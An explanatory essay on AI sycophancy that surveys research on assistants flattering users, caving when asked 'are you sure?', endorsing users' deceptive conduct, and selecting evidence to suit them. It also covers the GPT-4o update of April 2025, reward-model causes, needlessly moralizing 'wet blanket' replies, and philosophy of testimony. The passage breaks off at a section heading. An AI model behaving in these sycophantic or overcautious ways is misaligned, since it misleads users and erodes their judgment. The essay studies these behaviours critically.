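# When relying on an agreeable AI for intellectual discussion degrades a user's reasoning

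## What an agreeable assistant does, and why it does it

In AI research, sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to fit its answers to what the user believes or wants to hear, regardless of the evidence. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. Their makers then train them further to answer questions and hold a conversation. Many people use them to try out a thesis, look for objections, or get an opinion on a draft. An assistant that leans toward agreement can harm these users without stating anything false, because it repeats their own judgment when they wanted a separate one. The tendency drew wide public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

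Suppose a user writes that historians overrate the printing press as a cause of the Reformation, and asks for the assistant's opinion. The assistant calls this a sharp observation and adds that most Germans of the 1520s were illiterate and heard the new doctrines from preachers. Another user writes that there would have been no Reformation without the press. The assistant calls that a sharp observation too, and mentions the enormous print runs of Luther's pamphlets. The facts in both replies are true, but each user now believes that a well-informed party has considered the question and agreed with them. Neither knows what the assistant would have answered if they hadn't stated their own view first.

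### The forms of sycophancy

Those two replies mix several behaviors that researchers study separately. The simplest is agreeing with an opinion the user has stated. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta factual questions, sometimes adding a tentative wrong guess from the user ("but I'm really not sure"). Adding the guess cut accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's LLaMA 2 and the smallest in GPT-4.

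An assistant may also give the right answer and then abandon it when challenged. In another test, the researchers replied to each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The assistants often apologized for correct answers and sometimes replaced them with wrong ones, even when they had stated high confidence. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's doubt is some evidence of an error, so a little deference is reasonable, but these users gave no argument or new fact.

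Assistants can also adjust their feedback on a piece of work to what the user says about it. Sharma and colleagues asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, changing only a sentence saying that the user liked the piece, disliked it, had written it or had not written it. Comments were warmer when the user liked or had written the piece and harsher when the user disliked it.

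Sometimes the assistant approves of the user personally, saying that they think like a historian or were right to walk out on a friend. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) summarizes a 2025 study in which Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with human judges. The models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, including when the user had described manipulation or deception. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, reports work by Vennemeyer and colleagues showing that praise and agreement have separate representations inside a model, and that researchers can turn either up or down without changing the other. An assistant that has stopped flattering its users may therefore keep agreeing with them.

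Selecting the evidence is the hardest form to notice, and it is the form in the Reformation example. A *factual sycophant* says only true things but chooses those that support the user, so checking every claim in the reply would turn up nothing wrong. Ye and colleagues class this as implicit sycophancy, together with hedging that favors the user's view and leaving out the alternatives.

### Warmth, politeness and deserved agreement

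Each of these behaviors resembles a legitimate one. Changing an answer is reasonable when the user has offered a better argument, but not when the user has only repeated an objection. Praise is accurate feedback when the essay is good. An assistant can tell a bereaved user that grief is natural, or correct someone politely, without distorting the truth. A one-sided list of facts is appropriate if the user asked for the best case for one side, for example to prepare for a debate.

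*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. First, the user has expressed a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves. Second, the assistant shifts toward it, either by openly agreeing or by proceeding as if the premise were true. Third, that shift reduces accuracy or independent reasoning, or leaves out a correction that was due. To test the third condition, the paper suggests asking whether a knowledgeable, honest and objective adviser would have said something materially different. Warmth toward a user meets the first two conditions but usually not the third. The same is true of agreeing with a user who is right, because the adviser would have agreed too.

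This depends on what that imagined adviser would say, and people will disagree about that when a thesis is contested. Researchers avoid the problem in two ways. One is to classify each claim beforehand. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) label users' claims as invalid, contested or unverifiable before any assistant answers. They then count only *inappropriate agreement*, meaning approval of a claim that the assistant should have corrected, qualified or resisted. The other way is to compare replies to users who differ only in the opinion they state, as Sharma and colleagues did with essays and poems. An assistant that confirms both theses about the printing press is responding to something other than the evidence, and we can see this without knowing how much the printing press mattered.

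### How training on approval rewards agreement

The usual explanation for assistants' flattery is that it is an unintended result of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The maker starts with a language model that can continue text and tunes it on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The maker uses many thousands of these choices to train a second program, the preference model, which scores an answer by predicting how much people would like it. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the preference model scores them, and each adjustment to the assistant makes high-scoring answers more likely.

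An assistant's tendency to agree starts when raters compare answers. Raters can see at once whether an answer is pleasant and takes the user's side, but checking whether it is true may take hours. If they choose the agreeable answer even slightly more often than its accuracy warrants, the preference model learns to score agreement slightly higher, and the last stage of training then rewards the assistant for agreeing on many kinds of prompts the raters never saw.

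Sharma and colleagues tested whether raters in Anthropic's preference data favored answers that matched the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which weights each feature to estimate the probability that the rater preferred a given answer. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as well as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

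Raters can also reward sycophancy without liking it, because they fail to spot the error. The same researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and produced a persuasive reply endorsing each one. Claude 2's preference model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower in 45% of cases. Human raters, who had no internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to another user's stated belief, though some of them may have shared the misconception.

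Optimizing for these scores affects sycophancy less consistently than the theory suggests. During reinforcement learning, the last stage of Claude 2's training, some forms of sycophancy increased, including inflated feedback. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier stages must have contributed. When Sharma and colleagues instead used the preference model to select the best of up to 32 answers from an older model, two forms of sycophancy decreased.

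Later evidence further weakens the case against human raters. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, and 88.7% agreed that RLHF or similar preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later reanalyzed three collections of human choices, sorting users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. In all three, the most common result was a tie in agreeableness, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. On invalid claims about morals or personal relations, however, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment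 raters slightly favored the less agreeable one.

These findings are more compatible than they first appear. If most users in the data are right, raters can favor agreement for good reasons and still teach the model that agreement earns higher ratings. What the model learns then depends heavily on who the raters are and what they rate.

Developers now also have language models do some of the grading, and the instructions given to those graders can encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 amiable values. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for this. The researchers trained a small Llama model with each set of criteria and again with a set favoring the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, the amiable version agreed inappropriately more often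 in all 20 pairs, on average 39.9% of the time against 36.9%. The gap was small, and the team had picked values likely to produce one. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among several changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

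OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users also went well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it has since called wrong. Its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The trial could hardly have caught the sycophancy, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users' approval had also helped train the model.

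### How common it is now

How often an assistant agrees when it shouldn't depends greatly on the model, and also on how the user writes. In the widest recent comparison, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written to invite undue agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Averaged over the models, it was 34.2% when the message signaled that the user did not want to hear disagreement and 14.0% when it signaled openness to it.

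Many assistants now keep notes about the people who use them. When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models. The average increase was 7 percentage points, with increases of 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic and the messages were designed to provoke, so the rates can be used to compare models under these conditions but not to estimate how often ordinary users get inappropriate agreement. The models tested include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none released in the second half of 2026.

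For newer models, the public must rely mostly on what the makers report. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but gives slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning needlessly discouraging or moralizing ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with the models in September, describes the company's behavioral audit, in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a third scores the transcripts on several dozen traits. Anthropic warns that the scores serve mainly to compare models and are often hard to interpret in absolute terms. A falling score therefore shows that a model has improved on its predecessor under the same audit, but not how often users will encounter the behavior.

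Counts from real conversations are rarer than test results and more informative. Ye and colleagues cite data from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations without pushback from the user and in 18% of those with it. Claude models scored near the bottom of the range in the Meta study. The two sets of figures are based on different definitions, and perhaps on different versions of Claude, but they suggest that a near-zero test score does not mean a near-zero risk. The higher rate with pushback does not prove that pushback causes sycophancy, because people may push back most on the subjects where an assistant is weakest.

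### Why tests rank the same model differently

SycEval and ELEPHANT are two widely cited tests of sycophancy. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Ye and colleagues argue that both results could be correct because the tests measure different things. SycEval tests how a model responds when its answers to questions in mathematics and medicine are disputed. ELEPHANT uses requests for personal advice to test whether the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance, accepts the user's framing of a conflict or endorses conduct that other people condemn. A developer can train a model to stand by its answers in arithmetic without making it any less compliant about personal conflicts. For instance, OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, but the model still showed a good deal of it on ELEPHANT.

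Iyer reports that SycEval found sycophancy in 58.19% of interactions, with Gemini highest at 62.47% and ChatGPT lowest at 56.71%. The overall figure also needs care because it includes cases in which the user was right and the model changed a wrong answer to a correct one, which most people would call a good outcome. The highest and lowest rates differ by less than six percentage points.

Research is lopsided in the same way. Of the 70 papers in the review, 44 study assistants openly giving in on checkable facts, 16 study slanted framing or selective evidence on matters of opinion, and only one studies unspoken deference to the user's supposed abilities. Nearly all the experts (94.3%) consider sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagree about what counts as sycophancy. When they rated 24 behaviors from −3 to +3, the reliability of any one expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would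 mean perfect agreement. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74 and deferential language 0.21. Someone choosing an assistant for intellectual discussion should therefore check which behaviors a low sycophancy score covers. The assistant in the Reformation example would pass most existing tests because it didn't contradict any facts or abandon an answer.

### Testimony, autonomy and Bayes' rule

The philosophical idea of testimony helps in judging how far to rely on an agreeable assistant. Testimony is a statement that a listener may come to believe on the speaker's word. People know their own date of birth this way, and most of what they know of history and medicine. If an assistant gives an argument instead, such as a proof, and the user follows every step, the user no longer depends on its word. But a user who accepts its judgment that an essay is original depends on its word alone. Philosophers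 disagree over whether listeners need positive evidence that a speaker is reliable or may believe the speaker until they have a reason for doubt. An assistant's habit of telling users what they already think gives them a reason to doubt what it says.

Epistemic autonomy means governing one's own beliefs by reasons one has weighed, which can include reasons to trust an expert. A patient who accepts a cardiologist's diagnosis remains autonomous if they know roughly why cardiologists are credible about hearts and are ready to seek a second opinion if something does not fit. Sycophancy puts this autonomy at risk in an unusual way, because the assistant repeats users' own opinions to them rather than imposing different ones. Users can mistake the repetition for an independent reason and may then count their own opinion twice.

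How much a piece of evidence should move a belief is the subject of Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability. Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H once E is known. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

A historian thinks there is a 20% chance that a letter is forged. An ink test is positive for 90% of forgeries and 10% of genuine letters, and it is positive for this one. Among 100 such letters, we would expect 20 forgeries, of which 18 test positive, and 80 genuine letters, of which 8 test positive. The chance of forgery is now 18 in 26, or about 69%. The calculation is quicker with odds. The historian starts at 1 to 4, multiplies by 90/10, and gets 9 to 4. That multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

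Bayes' rule also offers a way to define sycophancy where no one knows the right answer. According to Ye and colleagues, Atwell and colleagues measure how far a model moves toward a user's stated view beyond what Bayes' rule would justify on the same evidence. This measure depends on how much the user's opinion should count as evidence, which is hard to decide. The user can apply the same rule to the assistant's reply. If the assistant would have approved the thesis whether or not it was true, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the odds that the thesis is true unchanged.

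## Deciding which parts of one's thinking to hand over

A user who discovers that their assistant approves of everything still can't work everything out alone. Someone with a thesis about the printing press, for example, has probably never counted the surviving copies of Luther's pamphlets. They take the numbers from bibliographers, who take many of them from librarians' catalogs. The user therefore has to decide which parts of the work to hand over and which to keep.

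### Why thinking for oneself can be irrational

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) asks how people can rationally believe that smoking causes lung cancer when they have never seen the evidence. Hardwig answers that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons. The layperson's reasons are that the expert has trained for years and carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig denies that these are evidence about cancer, because the case against smoking grows no stronger when one more person hears that a scientist has studied it. A Bayesian would count the expert's testimony as evidence, since experts assert truths more often than falsehoods. Hardwig anticipates this disagreement and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

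On this account, a person can rationally hold a belief even if they could never carry out the inquiry behind it, or judge or understand its results. Otherwise, Hardwig argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their culture learned more. Experts depend on one another in the same way. He describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the article was produced. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no individual does.

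He also draws a conclusion many philosophers dislike. Kant advised people to think for themselves, but a person who did so on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A layperson may raise an objection that is in fact devastating, but only the expert is competent to judge whether it is. If the expert rejects it, the layperson may have to accept that it was bad even though it still seems good.

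An agreeable assistant reverses this arrangement. Like Hardwig's expert, it has more information than most users on most subjects, but it may give way when the user objects. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, assistants often gave way when users merely asked whether they were sure. When this happens, the user, who knows less, has settled the question but believes the assistant did.

Hardwig says laypeople may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to social pressure. He thinks such bias matters less between peers, because they can test each other's arguments. A historian who gets an argument about the press from an assistant can check each step, so the assistant's tendency to please does limited damage, though the historian may still miss what it left out. A beginner who asks whether a thesis is sound has only the verdict to go on, so that tendency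 is reason enough to disregard a favorable one.

The argument for deference also requires experts to broadly agree. Hardwig says that when the best experts are divided, a layperson should suspend belief or admit to choosing on nonrational grounds. Experts disagree about much of what people like to discuss with an assistant, including free will, most of politics and the causes of the Reformation. An assistant can supply arguments on these subjects, but no expert consensus supports its verdict.

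### Deferring without giving up control

Elizabeth Fricker, in *Testimony and Epistemic Autonomy* (2006), sets out conditions under which people can defer to others and still govern their own beliefs. The speaker must be sincere, better placed than the listener to judge the matter, and so well placed that their judgment would almost certainly amount to knowledge. The listener must recognize all this and must not know of significant testimony to the contrary. People who defer on these terms act on their own assessment of who knows what. Fricker grants that a being who could find out everything firsthand would not need to defer, but humans who relied only on what they found out firsthand would know very little.

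An assistant can come close to meeting these conditions when asked what year Luther's German New Testament appeared. It does much worse when asked whether the user's own thesis is original, because its answer may reflect the user's hopes more than anything in its training. It is also unclear whether an assistant can be sincere at all. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) points out that most definitions of testimony require an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack.

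Linda Zagzebski went further than Fricker in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). Her *preemption thesis* holds that an authority's belief "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" rather than simply adding to them. She modeled this on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Drivers who obey a traffic officer, for example, follow the officer's signal instead of weighing it alongside their own view of the junction.

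Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose a doctor is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions and a patient about 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3, which leaves 34 on which they disagree. The doctor is right about 27 of those and the patient about 7. A patient who always defers gets 90 answers right, while one who overrules the doctor in half of the disagreements, with no way to tell when the doctor is wrong, gets 80.

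Zagzebski considers such deference compatible with autonomy because it rests on the person's own conscientious judgment that following the authority is more likely to give them a belief that survives their reflection. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a reply to critics, Zagzebski (2017) defines conscientiousness as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. She thinks we have no further test of a belief than whether it survives reflection on everything else in our minds, now and in the future.

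Her account also requires that the authority's belief would have counted just as much if it had been the opposite. An agreeable assistant doesn't meet this condition. It might well have given the opposite verdict, but only because the user had held the opposite view.

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people with no guard against a bad authority. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she argues that we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace ours with them. She returned to the subject in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021). If a trusted teacher tells a student something cruel or absurd, the student needs their own reasons to recognize it as such, but preemption requires them to set those reasons aside. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions with everything else we know. In the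 example above, the patient should certainly overrule the doctor if the doctor's notes record an operation that never took place.

Lackey has the stronger argument on this point. A defender of Zagzebski can answer that the student remains free to stop treating the teacher as an authority. But often the only sign that an authority has gone wrong is that they have said something implausible, and the student needs to know the subject to recognize that.

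Her guard does little against sycophancy, however, because it works when an authority contradicts something the person has reason to believe, which an agreeable assistant seldom does. The assistant's answers match the user's own reasons because the user's message shaped them, so the user notices nothing wrong. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, considers preemption especially problematic where the authority already shares one's belief, as is usual with such an assistant. Preemption would require a student with three good arguments for a thesis to drop them and hold the thesis on the assistant's word. If the assistant agreed only because the student had stated the thesis, the student's belief would then have no support beyond that statement.

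### Facts, understanding and criticism

Someone writing about the printing press might ask an assistant how many editions of a pamphlet appeared, why printing mattered to the Reformation, or what is wrong with their thesis. Facts such as the number of editions are the easiest thing to hand over. The number doesn't depend on what the user believes, a library catalog can confirm it, and the user loses little by not counting. The main danger is that the assistant will accept a wrong figure the user has already suggested.

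People often want to understand why something is so, which takes more than a correct answer. If they wanted only facts, they would seldom need to think for themselves. Matheson (2022) observes in *Why Think for Yourself?* that for nearly any question, someone else is better placed to find the answer, so the love of truth seems to count against intellectual independence.

Alison Hills developed the best-known account of the difference between knowing and understanding in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Hills argues that understanding why a claim is true means being able to follow an explanation of it, give one in one's own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons differ. Suppose a student learns from an assistant that cheap pamphlets helped Luther because they reached ordinary people faster than the authorities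 could suppress them. If the student can't say what should have happened where the authorities controlled the presses, or where hardly anyone could read, they know the explanation but don't understand it. Hills concludes that people normally can't gain understanding by taking someone's word for something, just as nobody learns to play the violin by being told how. An assistant's explanations can still help a great deal if the user then practices giving and applying them.

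Agreement interferes with that practice. A student offers a muddled account, the assistant calls it insightful and restates it clearly, and the student concludes that the restatement is what they meant. *Dead Cognitions* (Tuor, 2026) calls this *attribution laundering*, in which the model does the intellectual work and credits the user with it. Tuor expects human raters to nearly always prefer a reply that praises a confused user for touching on an important tension over one that begins "I think you may be conflating two separate issues". The essay offers no data for this, and Claude wrote 72% of the text, according to the essay's own color coding. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and users can check for it by trying to explain the idea the next day without the transcript.

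A patient can take the right dose of a drug without knowing how it works. Understanding matters when a person will have to defend a view, extend it to new cases or advise others. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that judging the evidence for oneself is still an appropriate ideal for experts, though much recent philosophy has abandoned it. Ten historians who reach the same view after studying the evidence separately give the public better evidence for it than ten who consulted the same assistant.

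People need criticism most when they think they already have the answer, which makes it different from facts and understanding. John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument for it in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that people are often wrong but can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion, and that they need the discussion because the meaning of facts is rarely clear without it. Our best-supported beliefs therefore have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Mill added that even when a belief is true, if nobody disputes it, the people who hold it forget the grounds for it and eventually what it means.

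Mill thought people must hear objections from those who believe them and will defend them in earnest, not just from their own teachers. Where a truth has no opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skillful devil's advocate could find. An assistant can play this part, drawing on more material than almost any human advocate. But the user decides how hard it should argue and when it should stop. If it concedes at the first reply, the user may wrongly think their view has survived a strong challenge.

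A user can let someone else look for objections, but must judge whether those objections succeed to avoid simply taking another's word. Criticism also can't test a view if it adapts to that view. An objection that nobody raised is harder to catch later than a wrong date, because the user has no claim to look up.

### How agreement weakens autonomy

An agreeable assistant's influence can be harder to notice than an overbearing expert's. When an expert pushes people into new beliefs, they can notice the change and resent it. An agreeable assistant doesn't preach, and the user leaves the conversation with the opinion they brought to it, so it seems like the safest partner for someone who values their independence.

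Autonomy requires weighing reasons, and people cannot weigh objections they have never encountered. Most people find it hard to see the faults in their own arguments, so they ask others to look for them. A user who asks an assistant what it thinks of a thesis has handed over that search. If the assistant approves the thesis whatever its faults, the user goes on believing it and wrongly thinks it has been checked. They then have less reason to show it to a colleague than if they knew that nobody had critiqued it.

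This argument can fail in particular cases. Some users had no critic to begin with and would have held the same view just as confidently, so the assistant's agreement did them little harm. Others are hard on their own ideas and disregard praise. The harm depends on whether the assistant's approval raises the user's confidence or replaces criticism they would otherwise have sought, which experiments would have to test. The argument still shows that leaving a person's opinion unchanged isn't the same as respecting their autonomy.

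In *Programmed to Please* (*AI and Ethics*, 2026), Turner and Eisikovits reach a similar judgment from Aristotle's ethics. Aristotle distinguished the obsequious person, who tries to please everyone, from the flatterer, who does so for gain. Turner and Eisikovits treat AI as the obsequious party and the companies that profit from it as the flatterers. According to the announcement of a talk by Turner at Bentley University's Philosophy Research Colloquium, AI sycophancy can take either form. In both accounts, sycophancy rules out true friendship with an AI. For Aristotle, the best friends care about each other's character and help each other improve, which a companion who approves of everything cannot do.

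Turner also says, in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, that a sycophantic AI deprives people of truth and that users subconsciously regard a computer as more objective than a person. If users do see computers this way, they will mistake an assistant's approval for an impartial check more readily than they would a friend's.

Turner and Eisikovits call sycophancy "a distinctively intractable problem in AI ethics". They attribute it to training on human feedback and say economic pressures make it worse. The talk's announcement traces it to people's liking for validation. These causes are real, but "intractable" seems too strong. The best model in the Meta study almost never agreed inappropriately, so makers can evidently reduce sycophancy a great deal, at least under test conditions. Turner and Eisikovits also outline other training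 methods that might cultivate "artificial virtue". The word "vice" fits the companies better than the software, because Aristotle held people responsible for vices acquired through their own choices, and an assistant's habits come from its maker's choices.

### When an adult chooses a supportive partner

Some people don't want a critic. They may hire an encouraging coach or show their poems only to a kind friend, and few people would say this reduces their autonomy. It would be odd, then, to try to protect their autonomy by forbidding them a kind AI assistant.

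This reply succeeds when people know what they have chosen. A poet who shows their work only to a kind friend doesn't usually cite the friend's praise as proof that the poems are good. Most users of a general assistant have made no such choice, because they only asked for an opinion. Enjoying the conversation also doesn't show that it served their purpose. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2026 experiment by Hall and Hart in which people preferred a validating chatbot but reported learning more from one that challenged them.

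Supporting someone sometimes requires challenging them. *Fatal deception*, an article on people who treat chatbots as therapists, explains that a therapist validates a patient's emotions while challenging distorted thinking. Dialectical behavior therapy makes this balance explicit by pairing validation with problem-solving and strategies for change. According to the article, validation without these stops being therapeutic and may reinforce the illness.

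A user who chooses a supportive AI also cannot consent for the other people affected by its answers. People who ask whether they were right to walk out on a friend may be content with a flattering answer, but the friend has an interest in a fair one. The same is true when a manager consults an assistant about dismissing an employee, or when a teacher will pass the conclusion on to a class.

An assistant's agreement does no harm when the user isn't relying on its judgment. One test is whether the user would act differently if the assistant had disapproved. During brainstorming they usually wouldn't, because they want many ideas and will sort them later, so enthusiasm for a bad idea only adds an item to the list. The enthusiasm becomes harmful if they then pick the idea the assistant praised most.

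Drafting is similar when the content is settled, as with a wedding speech, a letter of complaint or one side of a classroom debate. The user only needs help with the wording. But many writers find out whether an argument works by trying to write it down. If an assistant turns their half-formed argument into smooth paragraphs, they may miss a flaw they would have found by writing it themselves, so this kind of draft needs a critical reader.

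Encouragement can also be valuable for its own sake. A doctoral student who has been stuck on a chapter for a month may need to hear that this is normal and that they should write another page. But if they are deciding whether to spend another year on the project, they need someone who might tell them not to.

### Losing skills by handing over tasks

People often treat two complaints about AI assistants as one, that they agree too much and that people who let them do their work lose the ability to do it. The second complaint is about *cognitive offloading*, which means passing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list or a chatbot. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google, that poorly aligned AI could cause "cognitive deskilling". Recent experiments give this worry some support.

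The strongest evidence comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practiced mathematics with a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but on a later exam without AI, the students who had used it scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without a chatbot. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. These results suggest that students learn less when they hand over the effort of solving the problem.

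Adults learning a new skill show a comparable effect. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group averaged 50% on a quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others, and was not faster by a statistically significant margin. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations scored higher than those who had it write the code. The sample was small, and because participants took the quiz right after the tasks, the study doesn't show how long the difference lasts.

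Experienced professionals may lose skills they already had. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

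People may also lose track of what they can do. Tuor cites work by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which fluent AI output led users to overestimate their understanding. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression persisted even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate.

All of this evidence concerns offloading rather than agreement. The three studies of skill compared people who had used AI with people who hadn't, or the same doctors before and after they began using it, and none of them varied how agreeable the AI was. The colonoscopy system highlights suspicious tissue on a screen and takes no account of the doctor's opinions. These results therefore don't show that sycophancy makes people worse at reasoning. The two risks also call for different precautions. A student who has a blunt assistant write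 their essays may lose the ability to write one. A student who writes the essay alone and then asks an agreeable assistant whether the argument works will keep their writing skill, but may never find out that the argument is bad.

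## Deciding whether an assistant's word can be taken on trust

Users can check an argument by following its steps, but they often ask an assistant about things they can't judge for themselves, and then they must decide whether to take its word. Philosophers have asked since the eighteenth century when it is reasonable to take a person's word. Their answers need some adjustment for software, but they help identify the questions on which users can reasonably believe an agreeable assistant.

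### Two views of taking someone's word

David Hume and Thomas Reid gave the two classic answers. Neither doubted that people depend heavily on what others tell them. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life". But Hume thought this reasoning had to rest on experience, and that we believe reports because we have found that they usually match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the modern version of this view reductionism. Reductionism holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony.

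Reid wrote in 1764 that God gave people a tendency to speak the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear (quoted in Diller, 2010, *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*). He thought that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. In his view, children believe everything they are told until they encounter deceit, and adults keep much of the habit. Reid's modern followers hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless something suggests that the statement is false or the speaker unreliable.

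C. A. J. Coady, who revived Reid's position in 1992, argued that nobody could meet Hume's demand. If I check Alice's report by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I am still relying on testimony. Checking enough reports at first hand would take more time than anyone has. Coady concluded that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory (Metanexus, *The Epistemology of Testimony*). Tyler Burge similarly argued that we may accept what others present to us as true unless we have stronger reasons not to (Graham 2016, *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*). He thinks we have this right because believing what we understand others to say reliably leads to truth in normal conditions.

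In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) grants Coady that no one can show testimony in general to be reliable without relying on testimony, but she argues that a hearer needs evidence only about this speaker, making this statement, on this occasion. She calls a speaker trustworthy about a statement if they make it sincerely and are competent on the matter, meaning that if they sincerely asserted it on that occasion, it would be true. Hearers may assume sincerity as long as they stay alert for signs of its absence, and may assume competence on everyday matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, hearers need to know something about the speaker's abilities. She says that a right to believe speakers without assessing them at all would be "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating".

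Each view has trouble with some cases. Reid's default seems to allow people to believe an anonymous blogger they know nothing about. Fricker's requirement seems to stop a traveler from learning the way to a hotel from a stranger, or a three-year-old from learning anything from a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports evidence from social psychology that people are not very good at telling when a statement is false, which counts against Fricker's confidence in monitoring.

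### What the two views imply about an agreeable assistant

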